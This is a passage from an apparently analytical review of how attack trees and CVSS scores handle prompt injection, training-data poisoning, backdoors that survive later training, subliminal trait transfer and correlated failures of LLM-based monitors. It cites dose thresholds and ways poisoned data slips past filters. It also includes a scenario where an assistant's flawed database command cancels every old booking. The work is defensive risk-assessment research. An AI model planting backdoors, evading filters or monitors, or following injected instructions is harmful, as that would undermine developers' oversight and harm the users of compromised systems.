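It is much weaker for the step in which the model itself has to misbehave. The CVSS standard reserves "low complexity" for flaws that an attacker can expect to exploit repeatedly, but prompt injection often fails. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, against a system of six cooperating agents, direct injection through the user's input succeeded 19% of the time, messages passed between agents 31%, and instructions hidden in the output of tools 43%. These rates come from a different system and cannot simply replace the healthcare scores, but injection through tool output succeeded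 more than twice as often as direct injection, and both score 3.89.

The CVSS formula also doesn't account for which model is used. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the report of a large public competition, found that robustness varied substantially between families of models with similar capabilities. The more vulnerable models had not attracted more attackers, so the difference probably lay in the models. A hospital that switched from a vulnerable model to a more robust one might prevent many attacks without changing its CVSS score.

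Defences raise the same difficulty. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent several protections against prompt injection (such as rewriting the input into a standard form or marking instructions off from data) by changing the attack's complexity from low to high, which lowers its exploitability score from 3.89 to 2.22. Since complexity has only two settings, a filter that stopped a tenth of attacks would lower the score as much as one that stopped almost all, and a second filter would not lower it further.

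In one leaf of Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack tree, an attacker extracts patients' data from a model, which is possible only if the model has memorised the data. CVSS has no factor for memorisation, so they made it an assumption of the scenario. This was a sensible choice, but it means that the leaf's score entirely leaves out the property of the model that makes the leak possible.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, had already questioned the use of such scores. They rated 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, under CVSS and three other systems. Most of the factors barely varied, so they were little help in ranking the attacks. For instance, 55 of the 56 attacks came over a network, and very few required any privileges beyond an ordinary user's.

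The final scores varied more than this suggests. Base scores ranged from 5.3 to 9.3 for the eight attacks that involved poisoning or backdoors, and from 5.9 to 9.3 for the eight prompt injections. The separate factors, and some of the scores within a type of attack, hardly differ. Three language models did the initial scoring, and the researchers reviewed their reasoning. As a check, the models scored nine known software flaws and matched the official CVSS ratings exactly for seven of them. But those ratings were public, so the models may have seen them in training.

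The disagreement between the two teams is more troubling than the low variation. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated an indirect prompt injection as highly complex and dependent on a user's action, presumably because somebody has to ask the assistant to read the malicious material. Those ratings give it an exploitability of 1.62, while Nagaraja and Bahsi gave the same type of attack 3.89. Both scores are defensible, but the difference between them is larger than the effect of most of the defences in the healthcare study.

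Nagaraja and Bahsi knew of the earlier criticism and replied that CVSS would distinguish attacks better once analysts combined the steps into whole paths. Their own results do not support this, and the method could not have achieved it. An analyst who always takes the highest or lowest of several values can only get a value that is already on one of the leaves, so any combination of leaves that score 3.89 also scores 3.89.

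They acknowledge the "striking concentration" of scores around 7.5 and say it arose partly because they chose attacks that anyone could launch over a network. They also advise against treating paths with equal scores as equivalent. They argue that the tree shows where the effort in each path lies, and that the useful figure is how much the score changes when a developer adds a defence. The first claim is fair, but the second depends on how the score responds to defences.

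### Scores that fall for the wrong reason

Nagaraja and Bahsi wanted the difficulty of the execution step to depend on how the attacker got in, since some footholds are more stable than others. They give the execution step low complexity if most of the entry routes have low complexity. Otherwise they give it high complexity, which lowers its exploitability.

But an attacker uses one route, not the average of them all. We can test the rule on the published defences for the prompt-injection path. In one of the study's scenarios, the hospital first ties each session to an approved device, which makes a user's machine harder to hijack. The best remaining entry routes score 2.84, and three of the five still have low complexity. The path also scores 2.84, for a base score of 6.5.

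Suppose the hospital also protects accounts with stronger login checks and short-lived session tokens. Three of the five routes now have high complexity, so the majority rating becomes high and the execution step's score drops from 3.89 to 2.22. This lowers the path score to 2.22 and the base score to 5.9. But the new controls don't affect a malicious employee with a valid account, whose path still scores 2.84, so the base score should have stayed at 6.5.

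The rule also has the odd effect of making an attack look harder when the attacker has an additional way in, which contradicts the basic principle of an OR node. In a worked example with one easy route and one hard route, Nagaraja and Bahsi arrive at a path score of 2.1. Without the hard route, the same rules would give 2.8. This happens because ties count as high complexity. The study calls this "conservative", but the cautious choice for a defender would be the one that gives the higher risk.

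In the study's four published defence scenarios for prompt injection, the majority rule does not change the path score, because some other value always limits it. With a different set of defences, the rule might distort the score.

The order of the steps is a more serious problem for the published results. The tree requires an attacker to control the prompt channel before attempting either direct or indirect injection. But someone who plants instructions in an outside medical database needs none of the five entry routes, because the assistant fetches the text itself. Hardening all five routes is useful and reduces the study's base score from 7.5 to 5.3, but the score should remain 7.5 for an indirect injection through that database.

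### Assuming that the injection works

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses expert judgement to rate each leaf as low, moderate or high instead of assigning precise figures, and relies on the tree mainly for its structure. Its case study is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, read and send messages, and remember things between sessions. In the scenario, a hypothetical developer uses OpenClaw to help run an online booking business, including answering customers' emails.

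In one scenario, a malicious customer wants other customers' data. The attacker must both manipulate the model through an email and get the data out, so these two objectives sit under an AND node. As in the healthcare study, the analyst takes the highest likelihood rating within each objective, then the lower of the two results. The analyst combines this likelihood with the impact, which is high, to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

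With the default settings the risk is 9. Running the assistant's commands in a sealed environment without network access leaves the risk at 9, because it blocks only one of the tree's routes for sending data out. The messaging tool runs outside the sealed environment, and the chat program may contact an outside address when it displays a reply. The risk falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts who can receive emails and removes suspicious links from replies.

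The rating for manipulating the model stays high throughout. Van hamme and colleagues reason that the assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job, and they share the NCSC's view that no defence can rule out injection. The useful changes in the tree are all at conventional leaves, where a developer can check whether a message can leave the system. This seems the soundest way so far to include a language model in an attack tree, because the conclusion does not depend on an unknown error rate.

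If an attack tree assumes that attacks on the model will succeed, replacing the model with a far more robust one doesn't change the tree's risk estimate, even if successful attacks become rare. That may be acceptable when a single leak would be a disaster. For a less sensitive application, it could lead the developer to remove useful features when a better model would have been enough.

Taking the lowest rating at an AND node is cautious, because the chance that every step succeeds can't exceed the chance that the least likely one does. Taking the highest rating at an OR node can understate the risk. If an attacker had ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the rule would give 20%, but the chance that at least one worked would be 89%. Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores have the same weakness. Van hamme and colleagues admit that their rule may underestimate the risk when several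 moderate routes interact, and recommend examining all feasible routes as well as the easiest one.

The study also includes a scenario with no attacker. The developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and it writes a valid database command that omits the "unpaid" condition. The command cancels every old booking, and the payment system starts issuing refunds. In this scenario's tree, a leaf for the model's own error replaces the one for prompt injection, and its likelihood is again based on judgement, here moderate. Giving the assistant read-only access to the database reduces the risk from 6 to 3, and would also stop an attacker from using the assistant's access to corrupt the records.

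## Is corrupting a model through its training data a single step?

Corrupting a model through its training data takes several steps, though an attack tree can show it as one. The altered examples must get into the data, the model must learn the intended behaviour from them, and the behaviour must survive any later training. The attacker controls little of this after the beginning, and the developer's ordinary choices can decide the outcome even if nobody intends them as a defence. Replacing the model file, by contrast, is finished once the new file is in place. Nagaraja and Bahsi, for instance, put both attacks in the same branch and gave the branch one score.

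### Getting material into the data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested whether an outsider could place chosen material in large datasets. They examined ten image datasets whose publishers distribute only lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired and were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, the attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this.

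This part of the attack suits an attack tree. The attacker must control a listed address, and someone must download the files without checking them against published hashes. These two conditions can sit below an AND node. Each is either met or not, the first has a price, and a defender can remove the second. After the researchers alerted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended hash checks. The checks also reject images that someone has merely resized or re-encoded.

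The 0.01% figure mattered because researchers at the time measured the danger of poisoning by the share of the data that was poisoned. Earlier work had found that 0.01% was often sufficient, but the attacker there could change the captions as well as the images. Someone who buys a web address controls only the images.

### A number of documents or a share of the data?

Researchers who studied language models also measured poisoning as a share of the training data. An experiment from 2024, for example, gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data. A later study overturned the idea that an attack needs a fixed share. If it did, models with larger training sets would be harder to poison, because the attacker would have to supply more text. At 0.1%, poisoning a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, would take 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents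 of the average length used in that study.

That study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), came from a team at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the training data for the largest model contained over 20 times as much clean text as the data for the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double their standard amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

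The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, using the rise in perplexity (how unpredictable a text is). A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

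Smaller experiments gave similar results. When the team resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German, poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% had similar effects once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely weakened it.

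An analyst who had listed a larger dataset as a countermeasure in an attack tree would have to remove it. If anything, a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* offers a possible mechanism, using a single artificial neuron, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Let π be the poisoned share of the data and α the strength of the trigger that the attack needs. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives two rules:

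Model that does not learn its own features: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

Model that does: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If extra clean data makes the poisoned share 10,000 times smaller, the trigger must become 100 times as strong under the first rule but only 10 times as strong under the second. Large neural networks learn their own features, so dilution should protect them less than the older theory suggested. The share still matters in this account, though, and the account covers only a single neuron, which is much simpler than a language model.

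Souly and colleagues were careful not to overstate their results. The behaviour they tested, producing gibberish, is narrow and easy to recognise. They used models of up to 13 billion parameters, did not put them through realistic later training, and assumed that the poisoned documents would get into the training data. They also showed that 250 documents were enough, but did not measure the minimum.

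In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. With one kind of trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, gave a success rate of 20% in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and an intermediate number of documents did slightly worse than the smallest number, so the low figures are noisy. Still, 2,500 documents hardly worked here, although a tenth as many were enough for gibberish.

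Other results from 2026 conflict on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach an agent to add a hidden harmful action to its normal work. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and grouping the runs by share showed no steady trend.

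The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite. They gave models a hidden liking for a particular religion, country or politician. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples without changing their share had no benefit. This is probably because the liking had no trigger, so clean examples counteracted it directly. Clean examples have little effect on how a model responds to a trigger they never contain.

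Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and gave it requests to continue lists of numbers, all of which contained a trigger. They then trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of the resulting lists, none of which contained a word of German. This copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

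Their explanation is that the trigger and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training cannot separate them and tends to attach the habit to the task. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, so only the trigger can account for it. The team found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where clean examples raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

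With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the German habit appeared in 59% of answers when 30% of the lists were poisoned and in no answers when all of them were poisoned. An attacker who kept replacing clean lists with poisoned ones would have made a working attack fail. This conflicts with a basic property of attack trees, that adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail.

### A sharp threshold and three ways in

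In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways an attacker could compromise an agent that a developer is fine-tuning. The attacker can supply poisoned examples, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or plant hidden instructions in a website or tool they control, where a stronger "teacher" agent collects examples for a smaller "student". In the third case, the teacher follows the instructions, and the record of what it did becomes training data.

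An attack tree can show these routes as three branches of an OR node. The route through the teacher is harder to represent as a kill chain, because it starts as a prompt injection against one model and ends as data poisoning of another. The developer's own collection process writes the poisoned examples. Training raised the rate at which the students obeyed the hidden instructions from 17% to 100% in customer-service tasks and from 41% to 92% in web-browsing tasks.

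To find how few poisoned examples were enough, the team added them directly to about 4,000 clean examples from the customer-service tasks. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model leak the user's private information. It never did so with 40 poisoned examples, but it did in about 1% of tasks with 80 and in 97% with 100. Other experiments also found thresholds, or large differences in effect between amounts of poisoned data, but at very different numbers.

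| Study | Planted behaviour | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, after pretraining | 100 documents: fails | 250 documents: works at every size |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking data in customer-service tasks, after fine-tuning | 80 examples: 1% | 100 examples: 97% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking data in web tasks, after fine-tuning | 225 examples: first measurable effect | 454 examples: 99% |
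| Pallakonda and colleagues | A hidden harmful action, after fine-tuning | Under 750 examples: never installs | About 1,000 examples: often installs |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's command, after pretraining and all later stages | 2,500 documents: 1.4% | About 500,000 documents: 20% |

A steep threshold suits the simplest kind of attack tree in one way. If 80 examples do almost nothing and 100 nearly always work, "possible" and "impossible" describe most doses fairly well, and the analyst only has to know whether the attacker's dose is above or below the threshold.

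But the threshold number of poisoned examples varies between models. With 200 poisoned examples, Boisvert and colleagues' attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on one with 7 billion. The threshold also varies by chance between training runs. Near the threshold in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although the training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its examples, was almost the same in all four.

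Whether poisoning succeeds also depends on the developer's training settings. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports an experiment on 36 pairs of poisoned models. The models in each pair differed only in the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples shifts the weights. If a backdoor counts as working when the attack succeeds at least 60% of the time, 16 of the 36 models with the higher rate had a working backdoor and none of those with the lower rate did. Developers choose a learning rate to make training go well and would not normally think of it as a security control, and no attack tree described so far includes it.

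### What later training removes

Later training on clean data should be a stage of the kill chain where a defender can break the attack. The best-known warning against relying on it is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when a trigger was present. The backdoor remained active after safety training. They inserted it by fine-tuning, so the experiment left open whether a backdoor learned from scattered documents during pretraining would last as long.

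Hu and colleagues tested this on their command-running agents. After pretraining, the agents went through three clean stages of training, which were fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. With a different trigger from the one in the table and poison making up 0.1% of the data, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. The final rates for the smaller models were 52% and 13%.

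The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the harmful command, so these percentages can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of the 32 would succeed 93% of the time. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times.

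Straight after pretraining, the attack's success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor began to work. A defender who tested the model before fine-tuning would have found little sign of the backdoor, and would then have activated it through legitimate training.

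In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean training can also remove most of a backdoor. They studied programming agents built on a base model that someone other than the developer had compromised. When the developer received the model, the backdoor worked every time.

| Model size (parameters) | On delivery | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
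|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a change of one point is a single prompt. Reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged, probably because it rewarded only completion of the task. If the trigger never appears during this training, keeping the backdoor doesn't reduce the model's reward. Boisvert and colleagues saw the same result. Reinforcement learning raised their agent's success rate at ordinary tasks from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate stayed at about 99.7%.

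The two teams got different results for clean fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples, even when those examples came from the same source as the original training data, with the poison removed. The experiments differ in task, model and length of training, and neither team isolated why the results differ. Zhan and colleagues' analysis suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on how strongly the model first learned it and on whether the later training happens to counteract it. They also showed that an attacker who expects clean fine-tuning can prepare a backdoor to survive it better, so a developer shouldn't count on a reduction to 7% or 20%.

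A backdoor's initial strength does not fully predict how well it survives further training. Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor using several mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and in each case it worked almost perfectly at first. Further pretraining on clean data weakened the backdoors at different rates, and one that at first weakened faster than another ended up stronger. Nobody can yet say in general how much clean training is enough to remove a backdoor. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, completely removing a known backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

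Training on clean data therefore does not break the chain the way a patch does. It may leave the attack with a tenth of its original success rate or with nearly all of it, or it may turn a hidden weakness into a working attack.

### Filtering data that looks harmless

A developer could try to remove poisoned examples before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned data through four general-purpose safety models, which read each example and flag suspicious ones. On the data that an attacker had poisoned directly, none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The model that caught the most also flagged over half of the clean customer-service examples.

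The results were better only for the web-browsing data that the teacher agent had collected, where one filter caught 69% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. But the filter would have left more than 370 poisoned examples, and in the earlier web experiments the attack had no measurable effect only when there were fewer than 225.

The steep threshold makes a filter's value hard to state as one number, because the value depends on how many poisoned examples the attacker supplies, which the defender does not know. Suppose an attacker supplies 200 for the customer-service agent, and the dose results above hold. A filter that catches half leaves 100, and the attack still works 97% of the time, but a filter that catches 60% leaves 80, and the attack almost never works. If the attacker had supplied 400, neither filter would help.

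Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, challenges the assumption so far that a poisoned example has something wrong with it that a good enough filter could find. In one example, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too, although its training data contains no mention of animals.

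The fine-tuning method can greatly affect whether a model picks up a trait from its training data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they updated all of a student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a very small adapter, which is a common way to save money on fine-tuning, it did so 87% of the time.

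Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was only a by-product of LoRA, the most popular type of adapter. In their experiments, it peaked at certain adapter sizes and vanished when they updated all the weights. Feng and colleagues got a different pattern after tuning the learning rate separately for each size, and found that students with all their weights updated also acquire the trait, given far more data. The effect therefore does not appear to be only a by-product of LoRA. Nief and colleagues' evidence that it is fragile is more convincing. One of their students mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% for an untrained model.

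Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. If this always held, it would be useful in an attack tree, because a developer can check which model wrote the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports it, reporting no transfer through numbers between the OLMo and Qwen model families. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer even between unrelated models. They used small models from research families with documented training, and compared every student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

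| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

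The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. A shared base model makes the transfer strong. Transfer is still possible between unrelated models, but the gain is so close to zero that marking the attack "impossible" for them would be nearly accurate.

Ordinary text may carry hidden traits from one model family to another. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, preferences hidden in answers to everyday questions passed between families and survived all 11 data-level defences tried, including a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked. Feng and colleagues point to later findings that such answers keep faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often spot. The filters may therefore have missed something visible, but a developer relying on them would still have ended up with a model that had the preference.

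Rewriting the data does not reliably help. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that student models picked up a teacher model's preference from faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 points, and by 18 when the text contradicted it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that estimating which training examples cause a behaviour and deleting them is also unreliable.

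Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that subliminal learning can also pass on a backdoor and a tendency to cheat at tasks, though the effect depended heavily on the exact setup. The threat matters to developers who train on another model's output, but there is no sign yet that an attacker could rely on it.

Inspection could also fail in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, but for a different reason. An auditor who trained a test model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would have seen no German and approved them, because the backdoor appeared only when they were mixed with clean lists. Arif and colleagues' two files also did harm only in combination, but the attacker had made both. In Clarke and colleagues' case, the clean lists could be the developer's own data.

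If the content of the data does not show whether it is safe, its origin matters more. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. Such testing will miss a trait that appears only with an unknown trigger, but it at least examines the model, where the trait is visible.

### What a leaf can hold

Attack trees work well for recording the facts about a poisoning attack that an analyst can look up, such as whether strangers can add to a dataset, whether downloaders check hashes, and whether synthetic data came from a model with the same base as the target. Preventing an attacker from adding examples to a dataset blocks that path completely, however few poisoned examples the attack needs.

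The leaf for "the model learns the behaviour" is different, because marking it "possible" leaves out conditions that affect whether the attack works. The label would be the same for 80 examples or 100, for a finished model or one with three more stages of training ahead, and for a low learning rate or a high one. In published experiments, each of these differences has determined whether an attack succeeded.

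The leaf could instead hold one of the measured rates. This is well justified for the system on which the rate was measured, but less so when the analyst borrows the rate from another model. Most analysts will have to borrow one, since few firms can afford to poison and retrain their own models.

A test on one model sometimes predicts how well an attack will work on another. With 200 poisoned examples, Boisvert and colleagues' attack succeeded about 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a test on the smallest of these would have predicted the results on the other two. A test on the 3-billion-parameter model would not have predicted them, because the attack succeeded 47% of the time there. Draganov and colleagues trained three models from different families on the same two poisoned datasets, and their results are more discouraging.

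| Student model | Liking for Ronald Reagan | Liking for Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

An analyst who applied the Qwen figures to Gemma would get both the size and the order of the attacks' effects wrong, and so would guard against the less effective attack.

These experiments suggest that a rate measured on one model is most likely to hold for another when both share a base and a training recipe, the planted behaviour is the same, and the dose is far above or far below the threshold for both. Near the threshold, the rate may not hold even for a second run of the same recipe. The measurement also has to come after the last stage of training, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor was barely visible before fine-tuning.

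Even a well-measured success rate holds only for a particular number of poisoned examples. A leaf marked "97%" means 97% if 100 poisoned examples reach the training run, and the number that reach it depends on the attacker's access and on the filters. Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of access and relied on earlier work for the effect of poisoning, while Souly and colleagues measured the effect and assumed the attacker had access. To combine the two results, an analyst has to pass the number of poisoned examples from one leaf to the other, which can't be done if each leaf holds only a yes or a separate probability.

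## Can the chances of separate steps be multiplied?

Even a rate measured on the right model, with the right number of poisoned examples, covers only one attempt at one step. To estimate the chance of a whole attack, an analyst also has to account for further attempts, other defences and the remaining steps. Analysts usually do this by multiplying probabilities, which gives the right answer only if they know how success or failure at one point changes the chance of success at the next.

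### Trying again

If an attack succeeds with probability p and each attempt is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a p = 0.05 chance of success, an attacker who can make k = 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose that the attack always works on one target in twenty and never on the others. A single attempt on a randomly chosen target again succeeds 5% of the time, so a test with one attempt per target would give the same result. But the chance that at least one of fifty attempts on that target succeeds is also 5%, because every attempt has the same outcome as the first.

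An analyst would write 5% on the leaf whether each attempt on a target has an independent 5% chance of success, or the attack always works on one target in twenty and never on the rest. The two cases call for different defences. In the first, cutting an attacker from 50 attempts to 5 lowers the chance of success from 92% to 23%. In the second, limiting attempts on each target achieves nothing, and the defender should find out what is wrong with the vulnerable one.

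The chance of success also depends on the goal at the root of the tree. An attacker who wants one particular hospital's records may be stuck if that hospital is not vulnerable, but one who would accept any hospital's records can try fifty. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the hospitals' systems fail independently, at least one attempt will succeed about 92% of the time. If all fifty hospitals use the same assistant in the same configuration, a message may work on all of them or on none. The chance of any success is then closer to 5%, but a success could mean fifty breaches.

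Some AI companies' system cards, which report how the developer tested a model before release, now include figures that help to tell these situations apart. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an Anthropic model from late 2025 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The table compares these rates with three simple models of how attempts might be related.

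| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| All attempts independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| 4.7% of targets always fail, the rest never | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 63% of targets fail 7.5% of the time, the rest never | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

The reported figures are close to what independence would predict for ten attempts and far from it for a hundred. A mixture of vulnerable and resistant targets fits all three figures, but three are too few to establish that this explanation is right. The resistant 37% of targets might never fail, or might fail once in ten thousand attempts, and a test with a hundred attempts could hardly distinguish the two. The difference might matter to an attacker whose automated script can make many thousands of attempts.

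The next model, Opus 4.6, shows the same flattening. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment it was zero. A leaf for "the model follows the hidden instructions" would therefore need a different value for each interface, even for the same model.

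Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

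These are large improvements, but the difficulty with repeated attempts remains even at low rates. A rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts could mean that each attempt has an independent 0.13% chance of success, or that attacks always work on 2% of targets and never on the rest. Over 150 attempts, the rate would rise to about 18% in the first case and stay at 2% in the second. Even with a result of zero in 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable situations could still be about 2%, if the scenarios were a random sample of those a browser agent meets.

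Some companies don't publish enough data for this comparison. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that this is not the probability of a real breach. That average is consistent with an attacker succeeding at least once in fifty attempts about 85% of the time, if attempts are independent, or only 3.77% of the time, if the attack always works in the same few cases and never in the others.

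The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Differences between targets make it overestimate the success of repeated attempts, but an attacker who improves the wording after each failure can do better than it predicts. The person who persuaded the Freysa agent to pay out, on the 482nd attempt, could have learned from the earlier failures. The estimate for a prompt-injection leaf should therefore include the number of attempts it covers and whether the testers adapted their attacks between them.

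### Checks that miss the same attacks

Developers often use one language model to screen what another reads or does, and may add a third to review the result. Suppose each of two such checks misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of attacks. But if the second check misses half of the attacks that get past the first, both miss 2.5%, ten times the result of multiplying the two 5% rates.

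There is good evidence that different language models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

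Buying the second model from a different company is only a partial remedy. In a statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models had more similar errors even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

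Their experiment with models as judges is closer to a security check. They had one model mark other models' answers, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

A defender, however, needs to know how likely a second check is to miss what the first has missed, which depends on how often models fail on the same questions. Kim and colleagues' 60% doesn't measure this, because they looked only at questions that both models had already got wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in an older test gave wrong answers to 160 of some 12,000 questions. With independent errors, this would happen only if the models got about 89% of all questions wrong, which is roughly the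 result of guessing among ten options. Some questions are hard for all the models, and that difficulty is a common cause of their errors.

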